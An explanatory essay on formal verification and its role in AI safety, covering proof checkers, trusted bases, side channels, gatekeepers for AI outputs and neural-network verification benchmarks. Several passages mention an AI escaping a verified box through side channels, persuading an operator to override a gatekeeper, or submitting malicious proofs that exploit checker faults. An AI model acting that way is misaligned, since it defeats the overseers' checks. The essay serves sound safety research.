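# Proving AI safe and using AI to prove other systems safe

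## What does a formal guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The field is decades old and still small. In *Prediction*, an essay on how AI may change that, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that people have verified. He says the method is rare in industry because of the skill and labour that proofs require.

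AI safety researchers pursue formal guarantees in two ways. Some want a mathematical guarantee about an AI system itself. Others want AI systems to write proofs about ordinary software, hardware and control systems, so that an attacker or a misbehaving AI has less to exploit. Both groups use "guarantee" in the same sense, which is narrower than the everyday one.

### Specifying a sorting function

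A formal specification is a precise statement, in a logic, of what a system must or must not do. Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. A first attempt at specifying it might be:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order.

This specification is precise but wrong. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no two numbers out of order. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives a version for arrays, whose length cannot change. A loop overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, which leaves the array in order but erases the user's data.

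A second condition repairs the specification:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of xs.

"Rearrangement" means that every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. The second condition is not enough alone either, since a function that returns its input unchanged meets it without sorting anything. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes for Lean (a language for writing both programs and proofs), combines the two conditions in one short definition and then proves that an insertion sort program satisfies it.

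### Why a proof covers every input

A tester can run the sorting program on only some of the possible lists. There are 2³²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁶, lists of just ten 32-bit integers, and users may sort longer ones. A proof can cover every list because a list of any length is either empty or made up of a first number h followed by a shorter list t.

Insertion sort follows those two shapes. Given the empty list, it returns the empty list. Given h followed by t, it sorts t and then inserts h just before the first number that is at least as large as h, or at the end if there is none. The proof has the same structure:

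1. For the empty list, the output is empty, so it is in order and is a rearrangement of the input.
2. Suppose the program sorts t correctly. Inserting h puts it after every smaller number and before the rest, so the result is in order. The insertion adds h and loses nothing, so the result is a rearrangement of h followed by t.
3. The program is therefore correct for lists of length 0, hence for length 1, hence for length 2, and so on without end.

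Mathematicians call this induction. The second step is one finite argument about an arbitrary t, so it covers infinitely many cases, including unusual ones that no tester would have thought to try.

### The proof checker

Proofs about real software run to many thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in them. Verification engineers therefore write them in a formal language and check them with a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. In Lean, and in the older systems Rocq and Isabelle, the checker is the core, or kernel, of a much larger program that helps the user find the proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of one project in Lean, explains that the larger program's size does little harm because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

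The same reasoning makes writing proofs an attractive job for AI. A language model can produce nonsense most of the time and still be useful because, as Kleppmann points out, the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

### Three techniques, and what each returns

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are interactive proof assistants. A person, or now an AI, writes the argument step by step, and the software fills in the routine parts. If the attempt succeeds, the kernel has accepted a complete proof, which anyone else can recheck. If it fails, the user is left with an error message and a goal still to prove. The failure is no evidence that the claim is false, because the author may have missed a valid argument.

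An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is an automatic tool that searches for a counterexample instead of building a proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes the method: the user encodes the negation of the desired property, and the solver checks whether anything satisfies it. For sorting, the user might check whether there are three numbers that the program leaves out of order. The solver returns "unsat" if no such numbers exist, which means the property holds, and "sat" with a counterexample if they do. A solver can also run out of time or return an inconclusive result. For example, the solver dReal sometimes shows only that a slightly loosened version of the problem has a solution, which leaves the original question open.

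A "yes" is easier to confirm than a "no", because anyone can run the program on the three numbers and watch it fail. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that a "no" has no such obvious witness. The user must either trust the solver or ask it for a proof certificate, which is a record showing that the property holds that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an extension to Z3, a widely used solver, that writes out Z3's reasoning as a sequence of steps, each with a justification, for a separate verified program to check. Where Z3 cannot yet justify a step, it leaves an explicit hole, which always fails the check.

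Certificates matter because solvers are large and unverified. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), on the verification of cryptographic hardware, reports that the solvers Z3 and CVC5 each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no formal proof of correctness. An earlier stage of that research ran 363 queries through both solvers and found no disagreement, but the result covered only one value, 5, of a central parameter. The later Lean proof covers every positive value, and accepting its core theorems requires trusting only the Lean kernel.

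Model checking, the last of the three techniques, treats a system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and explores every state the system can reach. For example, it can check whether a junction's traffic lights can ever show green in both directions. If the check succeeds, the tool reports that no reachable state of the model violates the property. If it fails, the tool returns an error trace, a step-by-step run from the starting state to the violation, which engineers value because it shows exactly what went wrong. The number of states makes this difficult, since even thirty on-off switches have more than a billion combinations. Many tools therefore use a solver for the search and follow each loop in the program for only a fixed number of rounds. "No error found" then means no error within that many rounds, which falls short of a proof, although more elaborate methods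 do reach a conclusion about all runs.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean, namely the checker, the axioms, the specification, the compiler and the hardware. The best-known inventory of a trusted base is the one for seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. According to seL4's own summary, its proof of functional correctness rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks.

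seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* then lists what the theorem takes for granted. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for the ARM version) have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. The processor has to behave as the formal model predicts. Devices that can write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The compiler used to be on the list, but on some processors a tool now verifies its output for seL4, so the project has been able to strike it off.

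Other projects trust different components. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verifies a teaching operating system called xv6, but has to trust a Python script that copies the finished kernel into the proof assistant byte by byte. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that the Rocq checker itself runs on a computer, so the trusted base also includes the checker's compiler, operating system and hardware.

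Checkers can also have faults. In July 2026 Lean's maintainers repaired two within a week, either of which would have let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding the second, which was more serious because it worked even against the strict procedure that Lean's developers recommend for suspect proofs. A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, exploited this second fault. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the bogus proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in that version.

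A proof can mislead even when the kernel is sound. Lean lets an author settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is fast but adds the compiler to the software that must be trusted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates the danger by using a fault in a low-level string function to make Lean show its tick marks beside a "proof" that is plainly gibberish. A reader can catch this by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem, since each calculation done with compiled code adds an axiom to the list.

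The seL4 developers advise people who are worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems. That advice is sound when whoever wrote the proof wants it to be valid, but it applies less well to an AI system that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem in a separate trusted file, build the proof in an isolated environment and replay it through independent checkers.

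### The implementation gap and the specification gap

Suppose a programmer writes an insertion sort that accidentally drops repeated numbers. Under the specification, the output must be a rearrangement of the input, so this program has an implementation gap, which is a difference between what the specification requires and what the system does. Proof closes this gap because anyone who tried to prove the faulty program correct would get stuck at the second step of the induction, where they must show that insertion loses nothing.

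The program that always returns an empty list has a different defect. It meets the first specification, so a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of its correctness, but it doesn't do what people need. The difference between what a specification requires and what people need is called a specification gap. A proof can't close this gap because it only shows that the program meets the specification.

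Adding the rearrangement condition narrowed the specification gap without eliminating it. A clinic might list its patients in order of arrival and then sort them by urgency. The staff will expect equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, but the specification allows the program to shuffle them. The specification also sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible rearrangement until it finds one in ascending order satisfies it. For twenty numbers, that program might have to try 2.4 billion billion rearrangements, which would take about 77 years at a billion a second.

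Definitions can be wrong, as conditions can. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of "multiplication" in the proof assistant not representing multiplication. A flawless proof about it would then establish something other than what its readers think. The Lean Language Reference separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. A machine can settle whether the proof is valid, but someone has to check the meaning by reading the statement and every definition it uses, and comparing them with what people wanted.

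### Side channels

A specification can omit physical effects of a computation, such as its running time, power consumption or heat. A side channel is a route by which information escapes through one of these effects instead of through the computation's output.

A proof that insertion sort is correct guarantees that its output is sorted, but it doesn't cover running time, which can reveal how the input was arranged. Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on a thousand different numbers already in ascending order, and 499,500 if the same numbers are in descending order. The output is identical in both cases, but someone who timed the sort could tell which order the numbers started in.

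Such a leak matters little in sorting, but in cryptography it may reveal a secret key, and a proof that the code is correct gives no protection against that. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents proofs that cryptographic code computes what the published standards prescribe, but leaves side channels out of scope, even for code designed to take the same time whatever the key. seL4 has a proof of confidentiality, a stronger property, but the proof covers only the channels in the model. According to seL4's own account, timing channels "must be dealt with empirically".

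One response is to enlarge the model. *Granite* (2026) does this for a processor, proving that the circuit design meets a written contract that specifies what the hardware computes and what it may leak. The proof removes the processor design from the trusted base, but the contract, about 700 lines long, and the definition of what an attacker can observe remain in it. The theorem does not cover an attacker who measures something missing from that definition.

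Attackers can also violate the model's assumptions. In a RowHammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which ordinary models of memory don't allow. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes this as an attack on our understanding of the chip. More broadly, it argues that each layer of the machine added to the model lengthens the statement that people must read and agree with, so the work of review moves from the code to the specification.

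### The general form of a guarantee

Every formal guarantee is a conditional:

if assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ hold, then property P holds.

A formal guarantee can depend on assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of its main theorems: for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. The theorem states the size limit but doesn't mention Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on when it runs. Later testing exposed two faults, one in that runtime and one in a file parser that nobody had verified. Stated more fully, the guarantee is that decompression returns the original data if the data is smaller than one gigabyte, the Lean kernel, compiler and runtime are correct, and the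 hardware works as it should.

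## How does proving an AI safe differ from using AI to prove other systems safe?

The search for a guarantee about an AI system itself is called "guaranteed safe AI". The guarantee is quantitative and holds relative to a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Using AI to write proofs about other systems can be called "AI for guaranteed safety". The two approaches share proof checkers, vocabulary and many researchers, so readers can easily mistake a result in one for a result in the other. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the theorem is about, who or what wrote the proof, and which assumptions the result depends on most.

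The main difference is what the theorem is about. A theorem about a firewall stays true whatever AI system sits behind the firewall, so it implies nothing about how that system behaves.

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the theorem about the seL4 microkernel would guarantee just as much if a language model had written its proof. AI authorship does change how much work a proof takes, and therefore how much people can verify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that coding agents could make verification practical at scale. People would still do part of the checking. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that a person check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

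Where a guarantee is likely to fail depends on its assumptions. For ordinary software, the main assumptions are that the specification and the trusted base are correct. A proof about an AI system that acts in the world also relies on a model of that world, which is usually the weakest part. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, warns that its guarantees hold in an ideal model and that their real-world consequences depend on how well the model describes reality.

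### Four kinds of proof

| Kind of proof | What the theorem is about | Who or what writes the proof | Assumptions that carry the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about weights | The function from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes | Usually a specialised verification tool | The property is one that matters, and the tool's arithmetic matches the computer's |
| Proof about behaviour | What happens when an AI system acts in a modelled environment | Researchers and their tools, possibly with AI help | The model allows for everything that can really happen |
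| Proof about an output | One program, plan or other product of an AI | Often the AI that made the product | The specification excludes every harmful product, and nothing gets round the check |
| Proof about another system | Software or hardware in which no AI runs | An AI, with people setting the goal | The specification, the compiler and the hardware are right |

Proofs about an AI's weights or behaviour are attempts to prove the AI itself safe, while proofs about other systems use AI to prove those systems safe. Proofs about an AI's output fall between the two.

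### The four proofs on an electricity grid

Suppose the operator of a 50 Hz electricity grid uses a neural network to keep the frequency steady. The network receives frequency readings many times a second and sets how much power a group of large batteries supplies or absorbs.

A proof about the network's weights might establish that for every reading between 49 and 49.8 Hz, the network outputs a command for the batteries to supply power. The theorem covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would still be true if someone wired the batteries backwards and they absorbed power in response to that command. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, while people often want to verify how outcomes relate to inputs.

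A proof about behaviour needs some physics. If a power station fails and leaves the grid short of P gigawatts, the frequency starts to fall at roughly

50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second,

where E is the energy stored in the spinning machinery of the remaining power stations, in gigawatt-seconds. Take a loss of 1 gigawatt and an E of 150. The frequency falls by a sixth of a hertz per second. If the network and its batteries replace the missing gigawatt after 2.5 seconds, the fall stops at about 49.58 Hz. In this model, then, one can prove that the loss of any single one-gigawatt station never takes the frequency below 49.5 Hz.

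On a windy day the operator may run fewer conventional power stations, and E may drop to 100. The frequency then falls by a quarter of a hertz per second and reaches about 49.38 Hz before the batteries catch up. The proof is valid, but it describes a grid with more spinning machinery than the real one. A more cautious modeller would have let E take any value down to 100. The 49.5 Hz limit would then have been impossible to prove, and the failure to find a proof might have prompted the operator to buy faster batteries.

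Suppose a second AI system draws up dispatch plans, which set how much each power station will generate in each hour of the next day. A proof about one plan might establish that the scheduled stations can meet any demand within the forecast range without overloading a line, even if any one station fails. That proof depends on the forecast and on the stated capacity of each line. It covers only that plan, not the one for the following day.

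The control room's firewall contains no AI, but an AI might write a proof that every message the firewall lets into the control network comes from a machine on an approved list. The guarantee depends on the list being right and on nobody having left a maintenance modem connected behind the firewall. It does not protect against the neural controller, which is on the list, so the firewall would let even the controller's worst commands through.

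The firewall proof can still support the proof about behaviour, which assumes that the network receives accurate readings. An intruder who fed the network false readings could make it discharge the batteries at the wrong moment. A verified firewall makes the assumption more plausible by blocking one route for such an attack, but it cannot help with a broken sensor or a wrong value of E.

### Programs and plans that come with a proof

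If an AI writes both the firewall and its proof, the theorem is about an AI's output, but it is also about an ordinary program in which no AI runs. The difference between proving an AI safe and using AI to prove other systems safe then lies in how people use the theorem. Engineers who install the firewall and switch the AI off have gained a piece of verified software. To restrict what the AI can do, they could let it keep writing programs but require a proof with each one.

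A gatekeeper enforces such a condition. It is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only if an accompanying proof or check succeeds, and it turns many separate proofs about outputs into one general statement:

every output that passes through the gatekeeper meets specification S.

This holds for outputs that the AI has not yet produced, even if nobody understands how the AI works, because the gatekeeper discards every output that fails. Dalrymple and colleagues include this feature in their framework for guaranteed safe AI, which leaves open how developers built the AI and allows a proof about either the AI or its output. They contrast it with older proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI, which mostly limited the channels through which it could affect the world. Their design instead relies on verifying each output.

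*Proofs, Not Prayers*, a letter by Max von Hippel, co-founder of the software company Benchify, describes a similar approach called "scalable formal oversight". In von Hippel's example, a user asks an AI for a calculator app, and the AI must also prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours. He acknowledges that the approach works only for things that people can prove or disprove, so it will not stop a model from teaching someone how to make a chemical weapon. No agreed formula separates harmful explanations from harmless ones, so the gatekeeper would have nothing to check.

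The statement about the gatekeeper is also limited to outputs that pass through it. If the planning AI on the grid can also send messages to the operator, it might persuade the operator to override the check, even though every theorem about dispatch plans would still be true.

Rejecting an output can be dangerous too. The grid needs some plan for tomorrow, even if every plan the AI proposes fails. A plan might also pass every test for its own day but leave the batteries empty at midnight, so that no plan for the following day can pass. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The designers of the grid's gatekeeper would therefore have to show that a backup could take over after any plan they approve, which again requires a good model of how the grid behaves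 over time.

The gatekeeper is ordinary software with no AI inside. An engineer who asks an AI to help prove the gatekeeper correct is using AI for guaranteed safety to help build guaranteed safe AI. Combining the two approaches is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to attribute a given success to one of them.

### How the two ideas became entangled

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an influential early proposal, combined the two ideas by calling for both provable AI and provable infrastructure. People would use neural networks, which are very good at learning, to discover new knowledge and algorithms, then have AI rewrite the results as proof-carrying code. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Powerful hardware would run only programs with such a proof. Drones, DNA synthesis machines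 and other risky devices would have "provable contracts", meaning secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before allowing it.

People would stay in charge of the specifications, with AI helping them spot omissions. The AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that people would generally not deploy neural networks, because a language model's inner workings look too messy to verify. Their "provable AI" is therefore conventional software that does what a network has learned to do. On the grid, engineers would use the neural controller to discover a good control rule, rewrite the rule as a readable program, prove properties of that program and leave the network switched off.

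The blogger Bayesian Investor noticed that if powerful hardware runs only proven programs, it can't be used to train a new network, because training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. The plan would first need a proof that nothing dangerous could get out of the training run.

Tegmark and Omohundro also listed more modest goals, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. They argued that work on these goals would improve safety immediately and be a step towards proof-carrying AI. The argument is partly right, since both projects need better ways of finding proofs, but it encouraged readers to count progress on ordinary software as progress on AI itself. Omohundro separated the two more clearly in an online comment, writing that effective verification techniques already exist for software, operating systems and chips, while the AI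 and social levels are harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, named guaranteed safe AI in 2024 and defined it broadly. Their examples include self-driving cars, household robots, stabilising the climate, translating a program from C into Rust, and replacing old, faulty software with verified versions. In the translation example, the "world model" consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Once the translation is finished, no AI needs to run. By the table above, this is a proof about an output or another system, but they list it alongside a robot that must never hurt anyone in the house.

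In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, assessed three proposals separately. He considered proofs about a model's weights intractable, even for a model with only a few billion parameters. He thought that guarantees relative to a world model still require someone to show that the world model matches reality. He was broadly in favour of using AI to build verified software, but denied that it could replace work on AI safety. He argued that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will keep using AI systems and will have to deal with their risks. He also argued that a harmless tool becomes an agent when a simple loop repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out.

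Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She largely agreed about weights, but said that the approach is meant to provide guarantees about a formal model of the world, which might contain small neural networks, rather than about large AI models. She named electrical grids as a good fit for the approach and chatbots as a poor one, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify what safety means in it. She defended only this use of formal methods in AI safety. Even so, she expected it to gain strategic importance, largely by securing critical infrastructure, and saw AI's progress in theorem proving as a reason for hope. Much of the infrastructure work would involve proofs about systems that contain no AI.

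Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, distinguished the two most sharply. In 2025 he wrote that he was not trying to prove the AI correct and saw no future in applying formal methods to the learned component. In his view, any specification of human values would be open to exploitation. He would rather verify what surrounds the AI, including infrastructure such as SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. He would also verify the interface through which an AI acts, where the AI would have to prove that its code meets a specification before the code could run.

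Dougherty does not expect this to hold forever. He thinks an arbitrarily capable AI could probably escape a verified box through side channels. He is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, so that verified software could do real good in the meantime. He therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. In *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, the newsletter's issue for the end of 2025, he moved away from the label "guaranteed safe AI" because the word "guarantee" does not suggest one imperfect layer among several.

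His position does not rule out the more ambitious project. In an earlier issue, *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty noted that Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, was also trying to narrow the gap between specifications and the world by improving how people build and test probabilistic world models. He found this more reasonable than Omohundro's plan to specify physical systems formally from the bottom up. The programme has since shifted its emphasis, and the revised version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes extending the reach of "AI-enabled formal methods".

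The older label, "guaranteed safe AI", still covers both ideas. In the online series Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a session on benchmarks for AI systems that verify software, and *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced one on formal guarantees for frontier AI systems, including language models. A report of progress in "guaranteed safe AI" that spring could therefore have referred to either idea.

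### When success in one case is cited for another

In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses evidence about AI verifying other software to support a proposal for making AI itself safe. He proposes that people stop deploying their most powerful networks and instead extract the networks' knowledge into verified code. As evidence that this can work, he reports that AI systems now prove that existing code meets its specification 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. When the AI also has to write the code, it succeeds 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

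These success rates are for ordinary programs that people had already specified. To get from them to safe superintelligence, Tegmark also needs what he calls a conjecture, that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted as code. The success rates do not test this conjecture, because an AI can write and verify a sorting program without being able to express its own skill at recognising faces as a program that anyone could verify.

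Tegmark and Omohundro had similarly cited AI's progress on a library of formal mathematics in 2023. One system had automatically proved 56.5% of the library's theorems in 2020, and another reached 82.6% in 2022. They called such developments the foundations of provably safe systems. But Lummis cautioned when announcing the March seminar that the techniques behind the most impressive AI proofs, which are about mathematical theorems, do not apply directly even to software.

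Moving from proofs about software to proofs about an AI's behaviour is a bigger step still, because proofs about behaviour need an accurate model of the world, which a faster prover does not supply. On the grid, a better prover might finish the firewall proof in an afternoon instead of a year. It could also search more quickly for a proof that the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz, but the proof would not account for the operator having switched off a third of the spinning machinery unless someone put that into the model.

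In *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty warned that the venture capital flowing into formal methods would not improve AI security by default, and that people would have to apply the new tools to real problems in AI security and safety.

Failing to prove an AI safe does not mean that proofs about other systems will fail too. A proof about a firewall does not require anyone to understand a neural network, so the difficulty of analysing billions of weights is no argument against it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists promising uses of formal verification, including proofs about AI-written code, the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools, and containment measures. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave.

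*AI Security Priorities* is less careful. It introduces formal verification as a guarantee that "AI systems and the infrastructure" around them behave exactly as intended. Its examples are an agent that can work only within approved systems, processes that stay isolated, access controls, and limits on the data that can leave. These are all properties of the software around the model, so an AI confined this way could still draw up a disastrous dispatch plan and send it through a channel it is authorized to use.

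## Can a neural network itself be proved safe?

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, including a network with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These properties are narrow, and most concern small changes to a single input. No one has a formula that defines "safe" for a language model.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the usual form of the problem. The user chooses a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, and a verifier tries to show that

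for every input x in X, the network's output is not in S.

Often X consists of one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and S contains every wrong label. A proof then shows that no change of that size can make the network mislabel that photograph. This property is called local robustness, and it has to be proved separately for each photograph.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

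Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A verifier can use interval arithmetic to work out the range of every number in the first layer from the range of each input, then use those ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the use of interval arithmetic on neural networks to several papers from 2018 and explains that the method gives up precision for speed.

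A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the loss:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The true range is 0 to 1. When x is at most 1, the second term is zero, so y equals x. When x is above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. y could equal −1 only if x were 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it computes the range of each term separately, even though both depend on the same x. The range it computes always contains the true range, so it never certifies an unsafe network, but it can fail to certify a safe one, as it would here if safety required y to stay below 1.5.

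Splitting the problem at x = 1 removes the error. Between 0 and 1, the second ReLU always outputs zero, so y = x. Between 1 and 2, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so the verifier can drop them and simplify x − (x − 1) to 1. Together, the two cases give the exact output range, 0 to 1.

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least x − 1. So y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This again gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Zero is also a valid lower line for ReLU(x − 1), but it gives an upper limit of 2 for y, so searching for good lines can tighten the bounds.

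Other tools use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along fixed directions. Terms that depend on the same input share a direction, so a zonotope keeps part of the connection between them that intervals lose. In this example, the standard version gives a range of 0 to 1.5.

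### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU needs no splitting into cases if its input keeps the same sign throughout the range. Each remaining ReLU can double the number of cases. Fifty of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second. Verifiers use branch and bound to dismiss a whole group of cases at once when rough bounds show that the group is safe. No known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

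Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

A ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 when the clause "a or not b or c" is false and 0 when it is true. The specification can exclude values between 0 and 1, which would break the encoding, by requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for each variable x. For x from 0 to 1, that expression is 0 only at 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle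 fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, with time limits from 20 seconds to around 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for good sloping lines and splits the problem into cases when the lines are not enough. It settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

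Some of its 2026 results, as Ladner and colleagues give them:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Power-flow prediction for a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of grid limits stay small | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
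| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Robustness, from one altered pixel to all 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet 77 of their problems went unsolved, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy ones. In a ReLU network, difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs the permitted input changes can switch on or off. NP-completeness is also a poor predictor because it describes the worst case. The competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

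Making a network more robust also makes it less accurate. Kaulen trained classifiers to sort small photographs into ten categories, using a method that makes robustness easier to prove. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% were both labelled correctly and robust to changes of 2/255 of a pixel's range. For changes of 8/255, about 3% of the range, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. α,β-CROWN could not complete some proofs even with 1,000 seconds for each image.

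A safety proof relies on the verifier being correct, and this is a weak spot. The competition organisers recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. That test result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the tool correct. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "safe" answer.

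Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. An input very close to the boundary of the unsafe set can therefore be a counterexample in one calculation but not in the other.

### Results on transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use attention to set how much each part of the input contributes to the result. Attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, which makes transformers harder to bound. The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and the problems allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.

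A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those problems, compared with the winner's 123. The designers had filtered out most problems that have counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to catch a tool that wrongly answered "safe". The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the more reliable figure.

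Another benchmark, safeNLP, uses sentences from two collections, one of users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical queries, along with generated variants that have the same meaning. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the result. The verifier has to determine whether the small network gives the right class everywhere in the smallest box around the variants. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, finding that the property held in 418 and failed in 662.

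These proofs don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new paraphrase may produce numbers outside the box that the proof covers, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Checking a whole language model on every possible text by brute force is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box might have to try them all, and recommends restricting proofs to sets of inputs that a compact rule can describe. It also argues against the popular shortcut of limiting how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Such limits become looser with every layer and prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a transformer needs to carry out an exact algorithm.

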